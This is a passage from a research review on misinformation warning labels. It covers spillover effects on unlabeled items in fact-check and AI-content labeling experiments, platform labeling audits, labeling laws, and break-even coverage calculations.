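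The estimate for comments with links fits less well, because it is negative and the upper end of its interval is just below 0.034. If links to a fact-check had made people more wary, belief in the true posts should also have fallen, but it rose by a non-significant 0.04. With this many comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

Even if research firmly established that user comments have no effect, official tags could still have one. Few people expect strangers to correct every false post, but a tag from professional fact-checkers suggests that they searched systematically.

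If the implied truth effect were always a third of the warning effect, belief in the untagged false headlines in Clayton and colleagues' study should have risen by 0.08 with "Disputed" tags and 0.11 with "Rated false" tags. Both figures fall within the study's confidence intervals but are well above its estimates. A stronger label may therefore not produce a proportionally larger implied truth effect, although the 2019 sharing experiment, which used red stamps, suggests otherwise.

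Another null result comes from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a study mainly about AI labels in which one group saw "false" labels on some headlines. Those labels had no statistically significant effect on belief in unlabeled true headlines.

### Warnings that lower belief in true news

Warnings can also make people trust unlabeled news less. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles before they saw any headlines, modeled on the tips for spotting false news that Facebook put at the top of users' feeds. Belief in false headlines fell by 0.08 and in true ones by 0.12. This general scepticism effect was more than three times as large for true headlines as the implied truth effect in the 2017 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues.

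The researchers compare it to what psychologists call "tainted truth", in which eyewitnesses warned about misinformation overcorrect and recognize fewer true details. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) uses the term for a related problem, in which mistaken warnings reduce trust in accurate content. It concludes that a fact-checking system needs both good coverage and accurate labels.

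A tag on a particular headline shows readers which one to doubt, whereas a general warning leaves them to suspect every headline. The two also seem to interact. Among participants who had seen the general warning, those who then saw "Rated false" tags on some false headlines believed the true headlines 0.17 more than those who saw no tags, which was enough to cancel the damage from the warning. Perhaps people looking for false news pay more attention to which headlines have no tag. The interaction is statistically significant, but it is one of several in the analysis, and Clayton and colleagues had not predicted it.

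Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar loss of trust in a larger study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Everyone outside the control group first saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts were fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, each in one of two versions. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones that the researchers had made up.

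Four of the six versions lowered belief in the true statements in the United States, by 0.10 to 0.13 on a four-point scale, and four did so in Poland, by 0.13 to 0.16. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. One of the two fact-check versions emphasized who had made a false claim, and the other emphasized the claim itself. The first lowered belief in true statements significantly in the United States but not in Poland, and the second did so in Poland but not in the United States, so neither wording looks reliably safer.

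The fact-checks still did more good than harm among Americans. They reduced belief in the false statements by about 0.36 and made participants better overall at telling true from false. The tips and the news coverage did not improve this ability. A follow-up survey in the United States a week later found that all the effects had disappeared.

Hoes and colleagues did not label the statements that people rated, so their experiment is closer to a general warning than to a partly labeled feed. But such scepticism may mask part of the implied truth effect in experiments with tags, and the 2019 sharing experiment allows a rough estimate of how much. With two-sided stamps, which remove the implied truth effect, sharing of unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9 percent. If "FALSE" stamps alone cause the same scepticism, the implied truth effect in the feed with only those stamps was the full difference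 between 26.9 and 36.2 percent, or 9.3 points, of which scepticism masked 2.9. The actual figure is probably lower, because "TRUE" stamps may themselves have made unstamped headlines look worse.

### Reviews and studies on real platforms

Later reviews concentrate on the posts that carry warnings. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) concludes that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, by amounts that depend on the design of the label and the content. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combines 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. The labels in those experiments covered a high proportion of the false posts, which suits a study of warning effects but leaves few false posts unlabeled. Platforms that check only a small part of what users post leave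 a much larger share of false posts unlabeled.

*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* measures the effects of fact-checking on the platforms themselves. It follows stories that fact-checkers proposed at daily editorial meetings between December 2021 and June 2023, and compares those they investigated with those they set aside that had looked similar beforehand. It estimates that a fact-check reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8 percent, entirely because of stories rated "False". Users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories also became less likely to share misinformation later.

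*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) studies notes that users write to add context to misleading posts. It compares posts that received a note with synthetic controls, statistical composites that stand in for the same posts without a note. After a note appeared, posts spread through shorter chains of reposts than controls that had grown by a similar amount.

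Neither comparison can reveal an implied truth effect. Suppose that years of seeing fact-checks have made Facebook users more trusting of every story without one. That extra trust would have applied to the stories fact-checkers set aside throughout the study, and to the investigated stories until their ratings appeared, so it would be part of the baseline for both groups. If publishing one fact-check also boosted similar, unchecked stories further, the gap between the groups would widen and fact-checking would look more effective than it was.

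A platform could measure the implied truth effect by hiding all labels from a random sample of users and tracking how they treat posts that nobody has labeled. Pennycook and colleagues urged platforms to measure the effect, and complained that Facebook had made independent research extremely difficult.

### What online experiments can show

Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the experiments are good evidence that tags on some headlines can change how people treat other headlines. They are much weaker evidence of how large the change is in everyday use.

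Participants from Mechanical Turk differ from the general public. In the sample of Clayton and colleagues, 58 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 55 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Pennycook and colleagues reply that the relevant population is people who read and share fake news online, and that a nationally representative sample might not resemble that group any better. To get closer to that group in 2019, they turned away 1,406 volunteers who had no social media account or would never share political content. The sharing percentages therefore describe a politically vocal minority. Altay and colleagues matched their samples to each country's online population by age, gender and region, so an unusual set of participants is a less likely explanation for the small effects they found.

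The tasks are artificial too. Participants have to judge every headline, while people on their phones scroll past most of them. Altay and colleagues point out that asking people to rate a post's accuracy draws their attention to something they might otherwise never consider. That could exaggerate the implied truth effect, since people who don't think about accuracy are unlikely to wonder why a post has no tag. On the other hand, participants saw only a handful of tags in one sitting, and regular users may see them for years. Clayton and colleagues also had participants rate a series of political statements before seeing the headlines, and suggest that this may have made people more alert and the tags more effective.

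False stories were also far more common in these studies than in most people's feeds. Half of the headlines in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues were false, as were two-thirds of the items in the other two studies. Hoes and colleagues cite evidence that the average citizen rarely comes across misinformation. If readers already trust most of what they see, a missing tag can add little to that trust.

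Answers to questions about sharing are also hard to interpret because they have no consequences, and the results vary considerably between studies. Clayton and colleagues found that tags did not measurably reduce people's stated willingness to share. In the 2017 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the effects on sharing were tiny and not significant. Only the 2019 experiment found large effects. Participants in 2017 had rated each headline's accuracy just before the sharing question, which may have distorted their answers, so the researchers dropped the accuracy question in 2019.

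In defense of such questions, Pennycook and colleagues cite research by Mosleh and colleagues, who found that the political headlines people on Mechanical Turk say they would share also tend to get more tweets and retweets. This supports using the answers to rank headlines, but it does not show that a rise of 6.4 points in "yes" answers would produce a similar rise in actual sharing. On Facebook, friends can see what a person shares, which might make users more responsive to labels than survey participants are. But most users rarely post about news or politics, and for them a missing tag could change only what they believe.

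## Experiments with labels on AI-generated images and text

A fact-check tag is about whether a story is true, whereas an AI label is only about how a picture or text was made. People who see "AI-generated" on a picture may conclude that no camera took it. They may also conclude that the event never happened or that the caption is false, although neither follows from the label. When the label is missing, they may conclude that the picture is a photograph, that the event happened, or that the caption is true. Some researchers have asked participants how an image was made, some whether the event took place, and some whether the claim is true, which helps explain why their results seem to disagree.

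### What AI labels do to the items that carry them

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The labels made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "False" label. Participants trusted the labeled headlines less because they assumed that an AI had done all the writing without human supervision, not because they thought "AI-generated" meant "false".

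*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on pictures rather than headlines, with 7,579 American participants. Every label tested lowered belief. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who compare this study with the German Instagram study, report that in the American study "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a unit based on how much ratings vary) and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the German study, "AI-generated" alone lowered it by 0.27. The American data date from December 2023 and the German data from April 2025, so people may have become warier of AI in between. The German feed also included real photographs, which may have changed how people read the labels.

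Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading pictures, so any loss of belief was an improvement. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which people judged political news posts. Some of the posts used an AI-made image to illustrate a true claim. Labels made the images seem less authentic, as they should, but they also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were correct.

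Other participants have taken the label more literally. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, labeled political images and asked about their origin and truth separately. The labels strongly affected judgments of origin, and people saw less human involvement in a labeled image whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change judgments of truth or people's stated intentions to engage with the image.

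Labels on persuasive text seem to matter even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written arguments about four policies, including allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

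The contrast with images makes sense, because a picture is evidence that something happened only if it records a real scene, while an argument can be just as good or bad whoever wrote it. If a label does not weaken its own message, there is little reason to expect its absence to strengthen the message next to it, although Gallegos and colleagues did not set out to measure that. The risk of an implied authenticity effect is probably greatest for images and recordings that people treat as proof.

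### Unlabeled images in a partly labeled feed

In the German study, belief in the unlabeled posts rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.031. This rise was a fifth of the warning effect, compared with the third that Pennycook and colleagues found for headlines, but it was larger in absolute terms than the 0.011 in their 2017 experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that the absolute figure matters too, because platforms are unlikely to label all AI content and even a small rise in trust in unlabeled misinformation could add up to a real risk for society.

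How worrying the rise is depends on which posts it affects. For real photographs it was 0.024, which is statistically significant, unlike the 0.011 for unlabeled AI pictures. If that difference is genuine, partial labeling did almost no harm in this feed, because it made people rightly more confident in real photographs while their confidence in the unlabeled AI pictures stayed about the same.

The study is too small to establish this. The estimated difference between the two kinds of picture is 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013, so chance could easily produce it. The unlabeled fakes may have gained as much trust as the photographs, or none at all. Pawelczyk and colleagues call their evidence on this point weak. They had calculated the sample size needed to detect an effect of 15 percentage points, and this effect is one or two points.

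The difference could still be real, because participants could often recognize the fakes without help. They gave the photographs an average of 0.63 and the AI pictures without labels 0.27. The picture of Mike Tyson with the flag, in which his face tattoo has the wrong shape, scored 0.39, and one of British police and imams scored 0.11. A missing label will not persuade someone who has noticed that the tattoo is wrong. But this protection depends on how convincing the fakes are. Pawelczyk and colleagues published their results in May 2026 using pictures that had circulated in 2024 and early 2025, and more convincing images might benefit from a missing label as much as photographs do.

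The rise was also much smaller than the labels justified. If we treat the ratings as probabilities and apply the formula for warning-only labeling, a participant who knew that labels caught half of the fakes should have raised their belief in a typical photograph from 0.63 to 0.77, and in a typical unlabeled fake from 0.27 to 0.43. Participants had no way of knowing the coverage, and they responded roughly as if labels caught one fake in ten. On average, the missing labels reassured them less than they would have reassured a fully informed reader. The same small rise would be excessive on a platform that labels only one fake in a hundred.

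These figures give a rough estimate of the share of fakes that must be labeled for average belief in fakes to fall. If a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.092 and belief in each unlabeled fake rises by 0.011, the threshold is 11 percent. If the rise is 0.019, the threshold is 17 percent, and at the upper end of the confidence interval it is 25 percent. The estimate assumes that the rise is the same at any level of coverage. It would probably be smaller if labels were rare, because people who hardly ever see a label have less reason to notice that one is missing, and the true threshold would then be lower.

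The estimate of 0.019 may partly reflect the order in which participants saw the posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues counted a post as affected only if the participant had already seen a label. Their comparison posts therefore included those that people in the labeled groups saw before their first label, which came early in the feed. By simple counting, the affected posts came between two and three places later than the comparison posts on average. The statistical models adjust for the picture and the participant's characteristics but not for a post's position. If people became more trusting over the course of the feed for reasons unrelated to labels, some of that increase would show up as an implied authenticity effect. Trust would have to increase by about 0.09 over the twelve posts to produce the whole effect, which seems unlikely, but a smaller increase could account for part of it.

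The two labels also differed less than their headings did. The explanatory text under "Misleading" stated that the post contained AI-generated media and might mislead, so both groups learned that AI was involved. That may be why the warning effects were practically identical. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people would interpret the absence of a label that concerned only deception.

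The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and experienced with the internet. In the full statistical model, the rise in belief shrinks by about 0.002 with each year of age, which would imply no rise for people in their early forties. This result is exploratory, and only 20 of the 877 participants were 55 or older, so the study would need to be repeated with an older sample to draw conclusions about older people.

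*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also supports an implied authenticity effect, with more than twelve times as many participants. Exposure to partial labeling raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled content. A sample that large can detect very small changes, so the result is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large. The result also concerns authenticity, and people can accept that a picture is genuine while doubting the claim that comes with it.

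### Two effects that may cancel out

In a follow-up experiment, Sanderson and colleagues also looked for an implied authenticity effect. They showed people labeled synthetic images, then measured whether unlabeled synthetic images shown later seemed more likely to be human-made. They found only limited evidence of the effect, and the total effect was close to zero.

They explain this as the sum of an implied authenticity effect and a general scepticism effect, which were about equally strong in this experiment.

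The total effect is easier to trust than the split between the two effects, because researchers can randomly assign who sees labels but not who becomes sceptical. Researchers usually estimate the split with mediation analysis. They first estimate how much the labels increase scepticism. Then, among people who saw the same labels, they estimate how much lower the more sceptical participants rate the unlabeled images. They multiply the two figures to get the effect through scepticism, and the rest of the total is the other effect.

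For example, suppose labels raise scepticism by 0.2 points, and each additional point of scepticism goes with a fall of 0.15 in perceived authenticity. The effect through scepticism is then −0.03. If the total effect is zero, the rest of the effect must be +0.03, which the researchers would call the implied authenticity effect.

The second step is the weak one. People who report more scepticism may differ in other ways, such as being better at spotting flaws in synthetic images, and would have given low ratings with or without labels. If that explains half of the 0.15, the path through scepticism is −0.015 and the implied authenticity effect is only +0.015. Because the authenticity effect is calculated by subtraction, any error in the scepticism path reappears in it with the opposite sign. When the total effect is near zero, this method will produce two paths that roughly cancel whenever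 labels raise scepticism and sceptical people give lower ratings, even if nobody draws any conclusion from a missing label.

If Sanderson and colleagues separated the paths in this way, the near-zero total effect is solid evidence, but the size of each path is much less certain. Their explanation is still plausible because each effect has appeared separately in other experiments. Clayton and colleagues found that general warnings lowered belief in true headlines, and in two of the studies above, partial labels made unlabeled images seem more authentic.

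A better test would vary the two influences independently. One group could read a reminder that some of the images are synthetic and see no labels, while another could read the same reminder and see labels on some images. Both groups would have reason to be suspicious, so a difference between them would come closer to isolating what people infer from a missing label. The labels might still add some suspicion, in which case the test would understate the implied authenticity effect.

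When an experiment finds that labels have no net effect on trust in unlabeled images, it matters whether there was no effect or two effects that cancelled out, because the two effects may change differently over time. Hoes and colleagues found that the scepticism their interventions caused had disappeared a week later. People's expectation that a platform labels AI images might last longer, and would probably grow as labels became familiar. In that case, a ten-minute experiment could find no net effect even though regular users of a platform came to trust unlabeled images more.

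### An error that full coverage does not cure

All of these studies concern missing labels on AI images, which a platform could in principle fix by labeling more images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a problem that remains when every AI image is labeled.

In an April 2025 experiment, 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the European Union, saw 24 simulated social media posts. Each post paired a human-made or AI-made image with a true or false claim, and there were six posts for each of the four combinations. One false claim, that a fire had consumed the mansion of the musician Sean Combs, came with a photograph of a different fire from 2014. One true claim, about a strike by garbage collectors in Paris, came with an AI-made picture of streets full of rubbish. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no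 question about the claim, such as "Has Sean 'Diddy' Combs mansion in California been consumed by fire?"

A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on all twelve AI images and on nothing else. For a third group, the labeling was wrong for one in three posts. Two of the six AI images of each kind had no label, and two of the six human-made images of each kind had one. The researchers told both labeled groups that the platform adds the label if an image might be AI-generated. They told the control group that some posts on the platform contain AI-generated images.

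The table shows the approximate percentage of people who believed each kind of claim. The figures are for a typical participant and post. They come from converting the odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model.

| Claim and image | No labels | Every AI image labeled | A third of posts mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| False claim, human-made image | 28 | 32 | 31 |
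| True claim, AI image | 45 | 37 | 42 |
| True claim, human-made image | 35 | 37 | 35 |

Correct labels on every AI image reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images by about four percentage points, but raised belief in false claims shown with ordinary photographs by about the same amount. Overall belief in false claims therefore stayed at about 22 percent, while belief in true claims fell from 40 to 37 percent. People in the labeled groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, although this difference only just reached statistical significance.

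The rise for false claims with human-made images is better supported (p = 0.002). The published test combines the two labeled groups, but the wrong labels in the third group do not seem to explain the rise. It was, if anything, larger in the group with perfect labels, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

Participants used the label to decide whether the claim was true, but it indicates only whether AI made the image. Labeling more AI images can't correct that mistake and may strengthen it. The more reliably a platform labels AI images, the more certain people can be that an unlabeled image is a photograph. If they assume that a photograph makes the claim true, they also become more certain of the claim.

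It also changes how to interpret the German result. The extra trust in that study seemed to go mainly to real photographs, which was harmless because all of them showed events as they happened. By contrast, half of the human-made images that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used illustrated something false. A photograph can mislead through its caption alone, and AI labels don't identify false captions.

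In this feed, half of the claims were false whether or not the image was AI-made, so a missing label gave no information about truth. Participants did not know that, and their assumption may be more reasonable elsewhere. When the researchers searched fact-checking sites for posts that paired a true claim with an AI image, they found too few, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. If most AI images people see illustrate false stories, it makes sense to trust a claim somewhat less when its image has a label and somewhat more when it does not. But people who do this can still be misled by a false story illustrated with a real photograph.

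Whether the labels do more good than harm also depends on the mix of false posts. With the figures above, the gains and losses balance when about half of all false posts use AI images. If most false posts use old or miscaptioned photographs, even perfect AI labels would increase total belief in false claims. The estimate is rough, because the experiment used only six posts of each kind and asked people to look for false claims, which few people do while scrolling.

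Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. People may trust the platform to label every false post, and so assume an unlabeled one has been verified. Or labels may draw their attention to the dangers of AI and away from older kinds of deception. If the first explanation were right, belief in true claims with photographs should also have risen. It hardly changed, which slightly favors the second explanation, although an effect of this size would be easy to miss.

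Participants' answers also do not fit the explanation that they simply trusted the labels. After rating the posts, 67 percent of those in the perfectly labeled group said they thought some AI images had gone unlabeled, when none had. The question came right after an explanation that labels can be wrong, which may have prompted some of these answers. Still, a missing label should do little to reassure people who doubt that labeling is complete, yet belief in the miscaptioned photographs rose. Participants may have used the labels as a shortcut during the task and thought about their reliability only when asked.

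The third group saw labels on two-thirds of the AI images and, wrongly, on a third of the human-made ones. Belief in false claims with AI images was about 16 percent, the same as with no labels, so this labeling gave no overall protection against the false claims that labels are best placed to expose. It is unclear from the group averages whether people trusted the unlabeled AI images more or paid less attention to the labels they saw.

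Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on headlines, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that visual misinformation may work differently from text. That difference would fit the idea that where an item came from matters most when people treat it as evidence. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76 percent of participants wanted to see the labels on real platforms.

### Direct and spillover effects compared

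The table shows the effects on labeled and unlabeled items side by side. The studies used different measures, so effect sizes are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Change in labeled items | Change in unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, belief that the event happened (0 to 1) | −0.09 | +0.019 overall; +0.024 for photographs, +0.011 for AI images (not significant) |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Lower authenticity, belief and sharing, even for true claims | Higher authenticity |
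| *It Works When It Works* | Less perceived human involvement; no change in perceived truth | Close to zero for perceived human origin |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues, every AI image labeled, belief in the claim | About −4 points for false claims, −8 for true ones | Photographs: about +4 points for false claims, +2 for true ones (not significant) |
| Altay and Gilardi, headlines | Lower perceived accuracy and sharing | None found |
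| Wittenberg and colleagues, "AI-generated" label | −0.14 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Gallegos and colleagues, policy arguments | No significant change in persuasion | Not measured |

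## How much AI-generated content carries a label in practice

In labeling experiments, researchers choose what share of AI-generated posts carry a label. On a real platform, that share depends on how labels get attached, and every method in use misses some AI-generated posts.

### How posts get their labels

The simplest way to label AI content is to ask the uploader to declare it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube required people to declare realistic AI content, while X made this optional. Instagram's rule covered video and audio but not still images. People who want to deceive have no reason to declare anything, and honest creators may hesitate too, because labeled posts can attract less engagement. They also risk little by not declaring AI content, since *Governance of AI-Generated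 Content* (2026) found that only a few platforms do more about an undeclared post than add the label themselves.

Under the C2PA standard, the generator attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file, listing the tool and any later edits, so the label does not depend on the uploader's honesty. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but people can still remove it. A screenshot does not preserve it, and many platforms strip it. The AI Incident Database includes a report on a *Washington Post* test in which journalists posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. None kept the record, and only YouTube told viewers anything about where the video came from. Some files never get a record at all. In March 2026, Meta did not seem to be adding one to pictures made on its own AI website, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, although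 the company sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard.

Generators can also hide a watermark in the pixels. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, they found that platforms had removed most of the original signals, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognize files from some generators. A platform can use a hidden watermark to label a post only if it has software that looks for it. Visible watermarks need no software but are easy to overlook or crop out. Of the 31 posts the researchers found with an AI notice in the picture itself, 14 had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner.

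If a file has no marks left, a platform has to judge from the content whether it is AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that detectors, which are programs trained to recognize traces of AI generation, often fail on images from generators they were not trained on and on images altered to fool them. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it adds, though not labels based on more reliable signals. This protects photographers from false accusations, but it also lets deceptive uploaders remove accurate labels.

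### Audits that post AI content

In 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, made 516 posts of AI-generated content on five platforms and counted how many were labeled. Only 169, or 33 percent, got a label. Pinterest did best, labeling 55 percent of the AI images posted there in the test. TikTok labeled only the videos made with its own tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. On September 21, 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with more generators. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so this produced 17 files. They posted the files from empty accounts and checked for labels 24 hours later. They posted only the eight videos to YouTube.

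| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | – | 41% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |

In September the platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent. They could have labeled many more by reading the files, since 15 of the 17 already carried machine-readable signals.

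The rise in Instagram's labeling rate from 14 to 82 percent is too large to be chance, but the two tests used different files, so it doesn't reflect improvement alone. Meta's image generator may account for some of the rise. Rijsbosch and colleagues found AI metadata in the image they made with it, and Instagram labeled that image.

Seventeen files are also too few to say how well a platform handles any particular generator. YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI in March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, but missed the one OpenAI video in September. Indicator found that whether a file got a label depended on how it was made and even on the device used to upload it.

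Both audits counted labels that many users would never see, because Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. In a larger sample of public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 82 percent of YouTube's were directly visible. If the same was true of the test uploads, only about half of those on Instagram had a label visible to someone scrolling past.

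### Audits that sample public posts

The test files were easy cases because nobody had tried to hide their origin. Auditors who want to know whether other people's AI content gets labeled have to find it and judge for themselves what is AI-made.

In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics checked how much AI content on TikTok and Instagram was labeled. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that about one in four of the top TikTok search results showed AI content, and Rijsbosch and colleagues report that roughly half of that content had a label. On Instagram, the group found only 13 AI posts, three of them labeled. Creators had added most of the labels. A follow-up study of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos found that TikTok itself had labeled only 1 percent of the posts.

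Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for fifteen terms on sensitive subjects, such as "war", "migrants" and "police", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". By then, creators had added only about 40 percent of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had added the rest.

Three of the researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand and identified 75 deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or manipulated images or videos that could pass for genuine. Of the 43 deepfakes from the sensitive searches, 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 47 percent.

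Of the AI-made and computer-rendered posts in the sample, 58 percent had a label or some other visible notice. Labels were more common on posts found through the AI search terms, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to label the post. Labels are therefore most common where people are least likely to be fooled. A user who sees them on many harmless AI videos may come to expect them on fabricated war footage too, where they are less common.

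The share of deepfakes that carry a label may be even lower than 33 percent. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they will have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they considered genuine or could not classify turned out to have AI labels, but they had no such clue for convincing fakes that were unlabeled.

### Undisclosed AI in political advertising

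Campaign advertisements are a separate case because the sponsor decides whether to disclose the use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI through October 11, 2026. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it.

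The true labeling rate is probably lower still. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the group found some of the videos by searching for AI disclaimers, which can only turn up disclosed ones, and others through news reports and its own monitoring. As of September, 69 percent of 164 ads had no disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending, so campaigns tended to spend more on each undisclosed ad than on each disclosed one.

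Some campaigns left out disclosures without misleading voters, because they used AI only to replace stock footage of things like handshakes. But an ad for Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico delivering a monologue he never gave. No federal law requires a disclaimer on such an ad. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that more than 30 states had laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026. These laws most commonly require labels on deepfakes.

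### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits labeling duties between the companies that provide AI generators and the deployers that use them. Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty began on August 2, 2026, but generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Even the September audit took place during this grace period, so coverage may have improved since.

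Deployers must give deepfakes a visible or audible label that people can perceive without special tools the first time they encounter the content. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

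The exemptions leave many AI-generated items lawfully unlabeled. The largest is probably the one for individuals acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, which Rijsbosch and colleagues think could apply to a large share of social media users. Someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it for fun may have no duty under the Act to label it. Deployers also don't have to label deepfakes from before August 2026, although platforms still recommend old posts. Artistic and satirical works need only lighter disclosure. Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption for human-reviewed text, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers don't have to mark computer code or the results of standard editing, according to the European Commission's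 *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

Article 50 does not require social media platforms to label what their users post. A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they pose to society. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do so, but platforms may choose others.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and metadata on AI-made text, images, audio and video. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the rules also penalize removing labels and passing off human-made content as AI-made. Platforms must check uploads for metadata and flag suspected AI content even if the uploader hasn't declared it. Users can still ask a provider for a copy without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it themselves.

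California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. From August 2026, providers must embed hidden provenance data in this content and offer a visible label, which users can decline. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they detect and must not knowingly strip it.

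### How much coverage is enough

The effect sizes from the experiments give a rough value for break-even coverage, which can be compared with the audits. Suppose a platform labels a share k of its false items. Belief in each labeled item falls by W, the warning effect, and belief in each unlabeled one rises by I, the spillover. Average belief in false items then changes by

(1 − k)I − kW.

This is zero at the break-even coverage, where

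k = I / (I + W).

The share of false items a platform must label depends only on the ratio of the spillover to the warning effect. If the spillover is a third of the warning effect, that share must exceed a quarter, and if it is a fifth, a sixth.

In the 2017 headline experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, belief rose by 0.011 for untagged headlines and fell by 0.032 for tagged ones, which puts break-even coverage at 26 percent. In their 2019 experiment, willingness to share rose by 6.4 points for untagged headlines and fell by 13.7 for tagged ones, which puts it at 32 percent. The German image study gives 17 percent. These thresholds are imprecise because the spillover estimates are imprecise. Varying only the spillover across its confidence interval gives a range of 14 to 36 percent for the 2017 experiment and 6 to 25 percent for the German study.

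The German figure is the most relevant to AI labels on images and video. Instagram fell below that figure in March 2026, when it labeled 14 percent of Indicator's images. All the platforms in the September test exceeded it, and even the 33 percent for deepfakes on sensitive subjects is almost twice as high. Disclosure in political ads, at somewhat under 30 percent, probably exceeds the German figure too, but would fall below the 32 percent from the sharing experiment.

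Labeling can pass the threshold and still have little effect. With the German effect sizes, labeling 33 percent of fakes would lower average belief in them by about 0.017, less than a fifth of the reduction from full coverage.

The result also changes if the calculation includes false posts that AI labels are not meant to cover, such as old photographs with misleading captions. If half of all false posts use AI images and a platform labels a third of those, it labels only about 17 percent of all false posts. If the spillover is the same for the photographs, the labels would leave average belief in false posts roughly unchanged.

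### Why the threshold is only a guide

The formula treats the spillover as constant. The three experiments measured it in feeds where half or three-quarters of the false items had labels, but the spillover should shrink as people learn that a platform labels few fakes. Break-even coverage is 2.5 percent for the Bayesian reader described earlier, who believes half of all items are true and knows that checkers catch only 5 percent of the false ones. Instagram's labels may therefore have done no harm in March, even though their coverage was below 17 percent.

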